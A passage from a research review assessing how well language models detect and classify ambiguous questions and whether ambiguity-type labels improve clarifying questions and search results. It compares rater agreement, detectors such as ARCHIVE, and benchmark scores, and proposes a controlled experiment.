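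Using the strongest models as raters doesn't make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Although they came from different companies, these models shared about as many errors as three models from Google did.

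Leading models' errors correlated only weakly with those of small open-weight models, at 0.07 on average. But a panel of six leading and five small models reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, slightly below the 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. Adding different models makes the votes more independent, but weaker models also add their own errors.

Neither study tested ambiguity labels, so these correlations may not apply to MARCH. However, three of the models that assigned the types in MARCH also did the final check, so a misunderstanding they shared could have affected both steps. Even so, the final check rejected 74% of the items in MIRAGE.

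A team can look for shared mistakes by having people check 100 questions that all the models flagged and 100 of the rest. With the independent raters in the example, about 98 of the first group and 13 of the second would be ambiguous. If far fewer than 98 of the flagged questions are ambiguous, the models probably share false alarms. The second group is just as important, because the team needs it to estimate how many ambiguous questions the models missed.

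### Agreement between models and people

The best recent comparison of models with human raters comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one labelling task from each of 14 published studies, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes or whether it contains negative campaigning. The three authors and 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026 labelled 100 texts per task using the same instructions.

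On the seven tasks where human raters agreed most, Krippendorff's alpha among them averaged 0.61, and alpha between them and each model except the oldest ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, alpha was 0.28 among the raters and 0.29 to 0.44 between them and those same models. A model can therefore agree with people as much as they agree with each other, even on a task where neither the people's labels nor the model's are reliable.

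Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues compared each model's labels with those of one of the three people at a time. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched that person on 89% of the texts where the other two people agreed, but on only 66% of those where they disagreed. Two models gave different labels about 8% of the time on texts where all three people agreed, and 25% of the time on texts where they did not.

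Clearer instructions helped people and most of the recent models. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions with more explicit rules and advice on mixed cases. Agreement among the people (alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between several models and the people reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions.

These results are encouraging, though the human standard was low because the three coders had no training or practice round. GPT-5.5 also helped write the instructions and was one of the 13 raters, which may have made the instructions easier for models to follow. Nakamura and colleagues report similar results for three studies for which they had the original, more detailed instructions. But nobody has shown that models match people at choosing between syntactic and semantic ambiguity.

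Nakamura and colleagues recommend having people review the items on which models disagree, because those are most likely to reveal gaps in the instructions. Park and colleagues instead discarded any label on which their four models disagreed. That may have kept the labels in MARCH cleaner, but it also removed many borderline questions that would have shown where the definitions were unclear.

When a model and the official labels disagree, a team may want to know whether the model or the task is to blame. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, suggest having two new people label a small sample. They then estimate the share of the model's errors that come from the task itself:

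task share = human error rate / (human error rate + model error rate)

If people are wrong on 10% of items and the model on 30%, the task share is 10/40, so a quarter of the model's errors are attributed to the task. Xu and colleagues designed the method for ordered scales and calculate the share separately for near misses and larger errors, but ambiguity types have no order. A more basic weakness is that the formula uses only the error rates, so it gives the same result whether people and the model got the same items wrong or completely different ones. Looking at which questions both got wrong would be more informative and need no extra labels.

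### Detectors that sample answers

The simplest detector is a prompt that asks a model to judge the question, but the results depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B recognised almost none of the ambiguous questions when given a plain question-answering prompt, and its F1 score was 2.8. When the prompt included instructions about ambiguity, the model flagged every question as ambiguous and scored 49.7. The higher score doesn't show better detection, because any program that flags every question gets that score when a third of them are ambiguous.

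Other detectors sample several answers to the same question from a model and measure how much the answers vary. The table uses invented sets of ten answers to show why this is unreliable. Entropy, the measure of spread, is in bits.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Entropy | Ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Georgia? | Tbilisi 5, Atlanta 5 | 1.00 | yes |
| Where is the Colosseum? | Rome 5, Italy 3, Europe 2 | 1.49 | no |
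| Who was mayor of Tbilisi in 1912? | five names, twice each | 2.32 | no |

Any threshold low enough to flag the Georgia question, the only ambiguous one in the table, also flags the other two. The mayor question's score reflects only ignorance, so a better-informed model would lower it, but such a model might not lower the score for the Colosseum question. With a model that always answered "Tbilisi", the Georgia question would get a score of zero despite its ambiguity.

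*Clarify When Necessary* tries to avoid this problem by measuring uncertainty about what the user means. Its method, Intent-Sim, has the model write a clarifying question, simulate replies from several users, and measure how much those replies vary. For the Georgia question, some simulated users might say "the country" and others "the US state". Replies should vary less for the mayor question, because it has only one likely meaning. But a model can write a clarifying question for almost anything. For example, it can ask whether someone asking about the Colosseum wants the city or the country.

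Lee and colleagues also describe a method that Kim and others published in 2024, which compares a question with the model's own rewrite of it:

information gain = uncertainty about the question − uncertainty about the rewrite

When a model rewrites a question to be more specific, a large drop in its uncertainty suggests that the original was ambiguous. For example, rewriting "What is the capital of Georgia?" to specify the country rather than the US state should lower the model's uncertainty. But the drop will be small if the model knows only one of the two capitals, so the score depends partly on which model is used.

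*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) looks for ambiguity by changing the input. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) explicitly treats ambiguity as dependent on the model.

### Comparing answers for conflicts

ARCHIVE, the detector that Lee and colleagues built, looks for conflicts between answers. It works in five steps:

1. A small language model and a simple classifier read the question. If the wording alone shows a problem, as with "what is the", ARCHIVE labels it surface-detectable ambiguous and stops.
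2. Otherwise, a larger language model lists possible answers five times. ARCHIVE keeps the ten most frequent and repeats the common ones if there are fewer than ten.
3. A model trained on natural-language inference compares each answer with the nine others. It estimates the probability that one entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither.
4. ARCHIVE adjusts the weight of these three relations to suit the question.
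5. A classifier uses the results and the question to choose between knowledge-dependent ambiguous, closed and open.

For the Georgia question, if the model answered "Tbilisi" five times and "Atlanta" five times, 50 of the 90 comparisons would be contradictions. If it answered "Tbilisi" nine times and invented another city once, only 18 would be, all involving the invented answer. Lee and colleagues added false answers during training and taught the classifier to keep its label when they appeared.

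This training helps ARCHIVE ignore invented answers, but it may also make rare readings harder to detect. If the model gives "Atlanta" only once in ten answers, the pattern of contradictions is the same as for an invented city.

The table compares the methods on factual questions given without supporting text. All the methods used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The first two rows are calculated from the share of ambiguous questions in the test.

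| Method | F1, ambiguous | F1, clear |
|---|---|---|
| Call every question ambiguous | 49.7 | 0 |
| Call every question clear | 0 | 80.2 |
| Plain question-answering prompt | 3.7 | 68.8 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 49.7 | 2.4 |
| Simulated user replies (Intent-Sim) | 48.7 | 15.9 |
| Information gain (APA) | 50.9 | 64.1 |
| ARCHIVE | 61.3 | 85.7 |

ARCHIVE scores best on both measures, but its lead over the two trivial strategies is modest. The test used only 218 factual questions, and it favoured ARCHIVE because Lee and colleagues had trained ARCHIVE on other questions from the same dataset, with the same conflict-based labels. Several of the other methods had no such training, and the test marks sampling methods wrong if they flag questions like the one about the Colosseum.

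On the full test, with supporting passages where available, ARCHIVE's scores rise to 89.1 and 89.9. Much of the increase must come from easier questions, because about a third of the dataset consists of fragments, questions with unclear pronouns, and meaningless strings. ARCHIVE's F1 is 99.8 on those but 65.9 on knowledge-dependent questions such as the one about Georgia. Qwen2.5-14B scored nearly as well overall, at 86.7 and 88.2, when given the four classes and asked to reason step by step. ARCHIVE's clearest advantage is speed, since it took 0.13 seconds per question, compared with 2.13 for Qwen.

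Comparing the answers also seems to help less than you would expect from the design. When Lee and colleagues gave the classifier only the question, without the comparisons, F1 for ambiguous questions fell by just 1.6 points, to 87.6. The average F1 across the four classes fell by about 5 points, to 80.7. The classifier can infer a lot from the wording alone. For example, a question that starts with "How can I" is likely to be open.

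Lee and colleagues acknowledge that ARCHIVE depends on the inference model to recognise contradictions. This often takes factual knowledge, so ARCHIVE could miss cases like the two Billy Prestons. A large language model would know more facts but might find too many contradictions. In Kohli's study, when all nine models were wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the pairs had that label.

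### Which types models detect

The best-known scores by type come from CLAMBER, but they are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-3.5 when given two examples, and the accuracy of calling every question clear.

| Category | GPT-3.5 | Always "clear" |
|---|---|---|
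| Unfamiliar | 60.0% | 50% |
| Contradiction | 38.0% | 50% |
| Lexical | 58.8% | 50% |
| Semantic (pronouns) | 50.8% | 50% |
| What | 65.4% | 80% |
| Whom | 68.8% | 80% |
| When | 65.0% | 80% |
| Where | 63.1% | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues praise GPT-3.5's performance on the last four categories, which cover missing details. However, the tests for those categories had four clear questions for every ambiguous one, so calling every question clear would have been more accurate than GPT-3.5 was. In the other categories, half of the questions were ambiguous. Two versions of Llama 2 were exactly 50% accurate on pronouns, and their F1 scores show that they gave essentially the same verdict every time.

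CLAMBER has no syntactic category. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested syntactic ambiguity using statements rather than questions. They took 40 ambiguous sentences and changed individual words to produce 1,529 sentences in total. For example, "The man saw the woman with the telescope" is still ambiguous with "binoculars" instead of "telescope", but not with "book", because people don't use books to see. The set also covers lexical ambiguity and words that sound alike.

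The four small open-weight models correctly classified 36% to 53% of the syntactic sentences and 27% to 49% of the lexical ones. Google's Gemma had the best syntactic score, but only because it answered "yes" nearly every time and about half of those sentences were ambiguous. In some of the other tests, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-7B also did little better than they would have by giving the same answer every time, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a model can detect ambiguity.

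Karamolegkou and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these told ambiguous sentences from clear ones with over 90% accuracy. This may mean the models contain information about ambiguity that their answers don't reflect. But the test used 142 variants of the telescope sentence, and the last noun largely determines whether each one is ambiguous. A classifier could do well by separating things people see with, such as telescopes and binoculars, from things like books and dresses. A fairer test would train the classifier on the telescope variants and test it on a different kind of syntactic ambiguity, such as "old men and women".

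### Tests on newer models

These results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, because the tests of ambiguity detection used older models such as LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Newer models may detect ambiguity far better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol appear only in the study of shared mistakes, which wasn't about ambiguity.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) tested how well models identify types of ambiguity in business tasks. Each task contained three planted ambiguities, and the models had to name exactly three. Of the types Gemini 2.5 Pro named, 95.6% were correct, compared with 92.2% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 87.8% for GPT-5.1 and 83.3% for DeepSeek 3.2. But if there were only four types to choose from, as the study's four-part scheme suggests, guessing would be right 75% of the time. Because every task was ambiguous, the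 test also doesn't measure how often a model would report ambiguity in a clear task.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tested somewhat newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, along with two open-weight models. The models talked to a simulated user for up to ten turns and were not told in their instructions that the request was ambiguous. They usually tried to answer in the first turn and often assumed the wrong reading.

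*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which tested older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found that models can recognise ambiguity when asked to judge a question but rarely ask the user to clarify. A model that responds poorly to ambiguous questions could therefore still be a good rater. To find out, a team can have a current model label a few hundred of the team's own questions that people have already labelled, including clear ones. The team can then compare the model's score for each type of question with the score from giving every question the same label.

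## Testing whether type labels improve answers

Once a system has classified "What is the capital of Georgia?" as ambiguous, the label "semantic" adds that a word or name in the question has more than one meaning. To write a useful clarifying question, the system must also identify that word and its meanings. A label could still help the system choose the right kind of fix, such as broadening a question that it would otherwise narrow further. Several experiments are relevant, but none varies only the label.

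### Naming the type before asking

Tang and colleagues tested whether a model writes better clarifying questions if it first names the type of ambiguity. They gave Meta's Llama-3-8B the same queries with four prompts, each with worked examples. They used three types of their own: semantic, generalize and specify.

The test used three datasets. Qulac and ClariQ contain 198 and 298 web search queries, with thousands of clarifying questions written by people. RaoCQ contains 500 posts from the StackExchange forums, with follow-up questions that annotators judged relevant. The model generated several questions for each query, and the score was the similarity between the closest pair of generated and human questions. BERTScore measured this similarity by using a language model to compare the meanings of the two texts.

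| Prompt | What the model does before asking | Qulac | ClariQ | RaoCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | nothing | 77.9 | 79.3 | 60.0 |
| AT-standard | reads the definitions of the types | 77.0 | 78.8 | 59.9 |
| CoT | explains freely why the query is ambiguous | 79.2 | 80.0 | 60.5 |
| AT-CoT | reads the definitions and explains which types apply | 80.6 | 82.0 | 62.4 |

Listing the types without asking for an explanation lowered the scores by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Asking for a free explanation raised them by 0.5 to 1.3 points over the standard prompt, and asking for an explanation in terms of types added another 1.4 to 2.0 points. This further gain was statistically significant on all three datasets.

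These gains may not come only from predicting the type, because AT-CoT differs from CoT in two ways. The model sees the definitions of the types, and it also has to apply them. The definitions didn't help when the model wrote its questions straight away, but they might help when it explains the problem first. A fifth prompt that listed the types but let the model explain the problem freely would separate the two effects.

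The scoring may also favour AT-CoT. A model that has named two types will probably write questions for both, as in the example about mirrors in a small room. Since only the best match counts, a varied set is more likely to include a question that resembles a human-written one.

ClariQ rates each query from 1 (clear) to 4 (very ambiguous), so the gains can be compared by level. AT-CoT beat CoT by 4.4 points on the most ambiguous queries, as expected if naming the type helps. It also led by 2.3 points on the clear queries, more than on levels 2 and 3, although that 2.3-point lead wasn't statistically significant. If that lead is real, something other than identifying an ambiguity must explain it.

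Tang and colleagues had no correct type labels to check the model's predictions against. The model chose "generalize" for about 12% of the RaoCQ posts but under 2% of the queries in the other two datasets. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the predictions aren't random, since forum posts are longer and more likely to be too specific. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular post was labeled correctly. On RaoCQ, the gain over CoT was almost the same for all three types, between 1.9 and 2.0 points.

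### From better questions to better searches

A clarifying question is only useful if it leads to a better result, so Tang and colleagues also tested the prompts in simulated searches. A model simulated the user, based on a description of what that user wanted. In one version it answered a clarifying question, and in the other it chose from five rewritten queries. Each conversation lasted three turns, and the researchers ran a search after each turn.

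The first collection contained 198 web queries. Without clarification, the search scored 0.123 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well the top ten results put relevant pages first. After one clarifying question, the score rose to 0.232 with the standard prompt, 0.238 with CoT, and 0.244 with AT-CoT. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from asking a question, and AT-CoT's advantage over CoT accounted for only about 5% of it.

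AT-CoT scored higher than CoT in 16 of 18 comparisons across three collections, two kinds of interaction and three turns. The difference was statistically significant in six comparisons, none of them at the third turn.

Knowing when to stop asking clarifying questions mattered more than naming the type of ambiguity. On the same web queries, AT-CoT's score fell from 0.244 after one clarifying question to 0.213 after three. On a harder collection, offering rewritten queries led to worse search results than no clarification, whichever prompt produced them.

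Tang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between the quality of the clarifying questions and the search scores, with a p-value of 0.08. They suggest that the correlation wasn't significant because the document collection couldn't distinguish good clarifications from poor ones. A simpler explanation is the small sample, since the p-value fits a correlation based on just four points, one per prompt.

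The simulated users always cooperated and knew exactly what they wanted. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested AT-CoT with less helpful users. After the user's first reply to a clarifying question, a model had to decide whether to answer or ask again. It was supposed to answer if the user had replied precisely or refused to clarify, and to ask again if the reply was vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong.

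With Llama-3.1-8B, AT-CoT made the right decision 73.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for CoT and 71.2% for the model with neither. With Qwen2.5-7B, AT-CoT was right less often than CoT (64.3% compared with 66.4%), but both did better than the model with neither (57.9%).

With Llama, AT-CoT's gain over CoT came almost entirely from the precise users. CoT kept asking them for more information and was right only 12.7% of the time, while AT-CoT was right 74.5% of the time. Averaged over the other five kinds of user, CoT was slightly better, at 75.0% against 72.6% for AT-CoT. The effect was much smaller with Qwen. It isn't obvious why naming a type would stop a model from asking unnecessary questions.

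Luo and colleagues got a much larger improvement, to about 88% with both models, from a system that tracks which details are still missing and guesses the kind of user. However, the system chose from the same six kinds of user that they had used to build the test, an advantage it wouldn't have with real people.

### Changing the scheme in the prompt

Lee and colleagues changed only the set of types in the prompt. The model had to classify each question, then answer it if it was clear or ask for clarification if it was ambiguous. They scored detection with F1 and used BERTScore to compare the responses with reference answers and reference clarifying questions.

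| Model | Scheme | F1, ambiguous | F1, clear | Clarifying questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Zhang and colleagues | 36.2 | 28.6 | 82.1 | 80.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Tang and colleagues | 65.0 | 0.0 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Adobe study | 64.9 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 78.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Lee and colleagues | 69.8 | 64.2 | 83.7 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Zhang and colleagues | 69.6 | 36.7 | 81.3 | 82.0 |
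| Qwen2.5-14B | Tang and colleagues | 65.8 | 17.1 | 86.2 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Adobe study | 67.9 | 28.4 | 83.2 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Lee and colleagues | 75.3 | 64.8 | 86.7 | 83.8 |

The researchers' own scheme was best for detecting ambiguity with both models, and it had a large lead on clear questions. But the researchers had labelled the test questions using that scheme. A model that followed CLAMBER's definitions and called "How should I organize my desk?" ambiguous would be marked wrong. About a fifth of the questions in the full benchmark are open questions like this one.

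The prompts also described clear questions differently. The other three schemes have no class for these, so Lee and colleagues added one for questions that are "clear, specific, and unambiguous". Their own scheme has two such classes, one of which explicitly allows many compatible answers. The desk question isn't very specific, so a model could reasonably exclude it from the added class but include it in the one that allows many answers. The better detection may therefore come from a better description of clear questions and have little to do with the types of ambiguity. Giving all four schemes the same two clear classes would test this.

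The response scores are closer, and they partly depend on how well the model detects ambiguity. If a model mistakes a clear question for an ambiguous one, it asks a clarifying question instead of answering, which presumably lowers its answer score. With the scheme from Tang and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B called almost every question ambiguous. This probably helps explain why it got the best score for clarifying questions and one of the worst for answers.

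More detailed labels did not lead to better clarifying questions. The eight categories from Zhang and colleagues produced the lowest scores with both models. The scheme from Lee and colleagues, which has only two classes of ambiguous question, scored highest with Qwen and second highest with LLaMA. The experiment didn't include a version without types, so it can't show whether any of the schemes works better than simply telling the model that a question may be ambiguous.

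### Typing and clarifying in CLARION

CLARION, the question-answering system that Park and colleagues built for MARCH, first checks the question for ambiguity. If it finds one, it identifies the type, writes two clarified questions, searches for evidence on each, and combines the results into one answer.

Park and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured the effect with two main scores. The first is the share of expected short answers that appear word for word in the system's answer. For the second, a separate program tries to answer each clarified question using only the system's answer, and F1 measures how closely its results match the expected ones. The table gives the average of the two scores.

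| Model | Full system | Without clarified questions | Without clarified questions or detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 33.6 | 25.3 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.7 | 23.3 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 29.3 | 23.3 | 24.4 |

Removing the clarified questions lowered scores by 4.4 to 8.2 points. Removing detection as well, and the type label with it, lowered Qwen's score by another 1.9 points and Gemini's by 0.4, but raised DeepSeek's by 1.1. The pattern was the same on ASQA, a set of simpler ambiguous questions that need long answers. Removing the clarified questions there lowered scores by 1.6 to 7.5 points, and removing detection as well changed them by less than a point either way.

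So identifying a question as ambiguous and labeling its type helps CLARION very little unless it also writes out the readings. The experiments don't show whether the label helps when CLARION does write them, because Park and colleagues never removed the label alone. In the full system, the component that writes the clarified questions receives the type as one field in a longer analysis, which also describes the unclear parts of the question and the information that would resolve them. If the analysis already states that "Georgia" could be a country or a US state, the label "semantic" probably adds nothing.

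CLARION also makes little use of the label. Park and colleagues pair each type with an action: resolve the structure, generalize the question, or interpret the word. But the prompt for writing clarified questions leaves out these actions and calls for two "specific" versions whatever the type, which is the wrong instruction for a question that is already too specific. A fairer test of the label would use a different prompt for each type.

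Some of the gain from clarified questions may come from the format of the test. Each item in MARCH combines two short answers, and CLARION writes two clarified questions, so CLARION is more likely to give two answers than a system that answers the original question directly. CLARION also did better than the other systems on most measures for ordinary MuSiQue questions, which suggests that some of its advantage is unrelated to ambiguity. The full system also took longer. With Qwen, it needed 9.0 seconds per question, compared with 5.0 without the clarified questions and 0.7 for a basic search-and-answer system.

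The two graduate students who answered MARCH questions scored 73.0 and 62.0 on the two measures, while CLARION's best scores were 38.7 and 28.4. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the gap doesn't show how much of the improvement could come from better type labels, because people and systems also differ in how well they search and keep track of several steps. The students' scores were also well short of 100, perhaps partly because some of the official answers are doubtful, like the one about the Indy car race.

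Breaking the results down by type doesn't isolate the label's effect either, because CLARION handled every type with the same procedure. The breakdown can show that one type is harder than another. Park and colleagues print one failure of each type, and in all three CLARION settled on a single reading. One question asks which city borders the place where someone worked, and identifies that person only as having gone to California during the gold rush. CLARION answered "Stockton", but the official answer names Brooklyn and Traverse City. A correct type label wouldn't have supplied either missing place.

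### Matching the response to the type

A label could also help a system choose how to respond. The survey by Tanjim and colleagues recommends only silent rewriting for syntactic ambiguity, but it also allows long answers and clarifying questions when the ambiguity is semantic or contextual.

By that rule, a system loses nothing if it can't tell semantic from contextual ambiguity, because the recommended response is the same for both. Only the syntactic label makes a difference, and Tanjim and colleagues don't report an experiment to support that difference. If they had fragments like "Business event" in mind, a long answer would be impractical because the user could want almost anything, but then the obvious response would be to ask what the user wants.

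The risks of each response don't depend on the type of ambiguity. For example, a medical chatbot might ask which of two drugs with similar names the user means, while a film website could show results for two films with the same title. Both users' questions are semantically ambiguous, but the better response depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

The searches by Tang and colleagues offer a little evidence about how to respond. Asking a question and using the reply gave better results than offering five rewritten queries, in every collection and with every prompt. But they didn't report these results by type, so they don't show whether the best response depends on the type of ambiguity. Tanjim and colleagues call the choice between responses an open problem. They suggest training a system on simulated conversations and rewarding it for accurate answers and satisfied users. A system trained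 this way might learn to choose well without labelling the type of ambiguity.

### An experiment that would isolate the label

To measure what the label adds, researchers could take questions that people have already confirmed as ambiguous, with a checked type and a full list of readings. The same model would then write clarifying questions under five conditions. For the Georgia question, these would be:

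| Condition | What the model is told |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity only | The question is ambiguous. |
| Correct type | The question is ambiguous, and the type is semantic. |
| Wrong type | The question is ambiguous, and the type is syntactic. |
| Unclear words | The question is ambiguous because of the word "Georgia". |
| Words and type | The question is ambiguous because of the word "Georgia", and the type is semantic. |

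The prompts should include the same definitions in every condition, and the model should write the same number of questions and give explanations of about the same length. If the wrong type label helps as much as the correct one, the benefit comes from having any label at all. If the correct label helps on its own but adds nothing once the prompt identifies the unclear words, raters would do better to mark those words instead.

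The test should measure whether users get the right answer. Each simulated user would have one reading of their question in mind, and the researchers would count how often the system answered that reading correctly and how many questions it asked first. A smaller test with real people would show whether they understand the system's questions. To find out whether types call for different responses, the researchers could also try rewriting each user question, giving a long answer and asking a clarifying question, then check whether the best of the three depends on the type.

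The test should use current models. The experiments so far used models released between 2023 and 2025, and a stronger model may identify the type without a label.

The test also needs enough questions. Suppose the label turns a wrong answer into a right one for 9% of questions and a right answer into a wrong one for 6%, a net gain of three percentage points. Researchers would need about 1,300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual significance level. MARCH is large enough, but the percentages Park and colleagues report for CLARION are consistent with a test on only 510 questions, which would probably miss an effect of this size. If the label helped with 15% of questions and hurt with 5%, about 150 questions would be enough.
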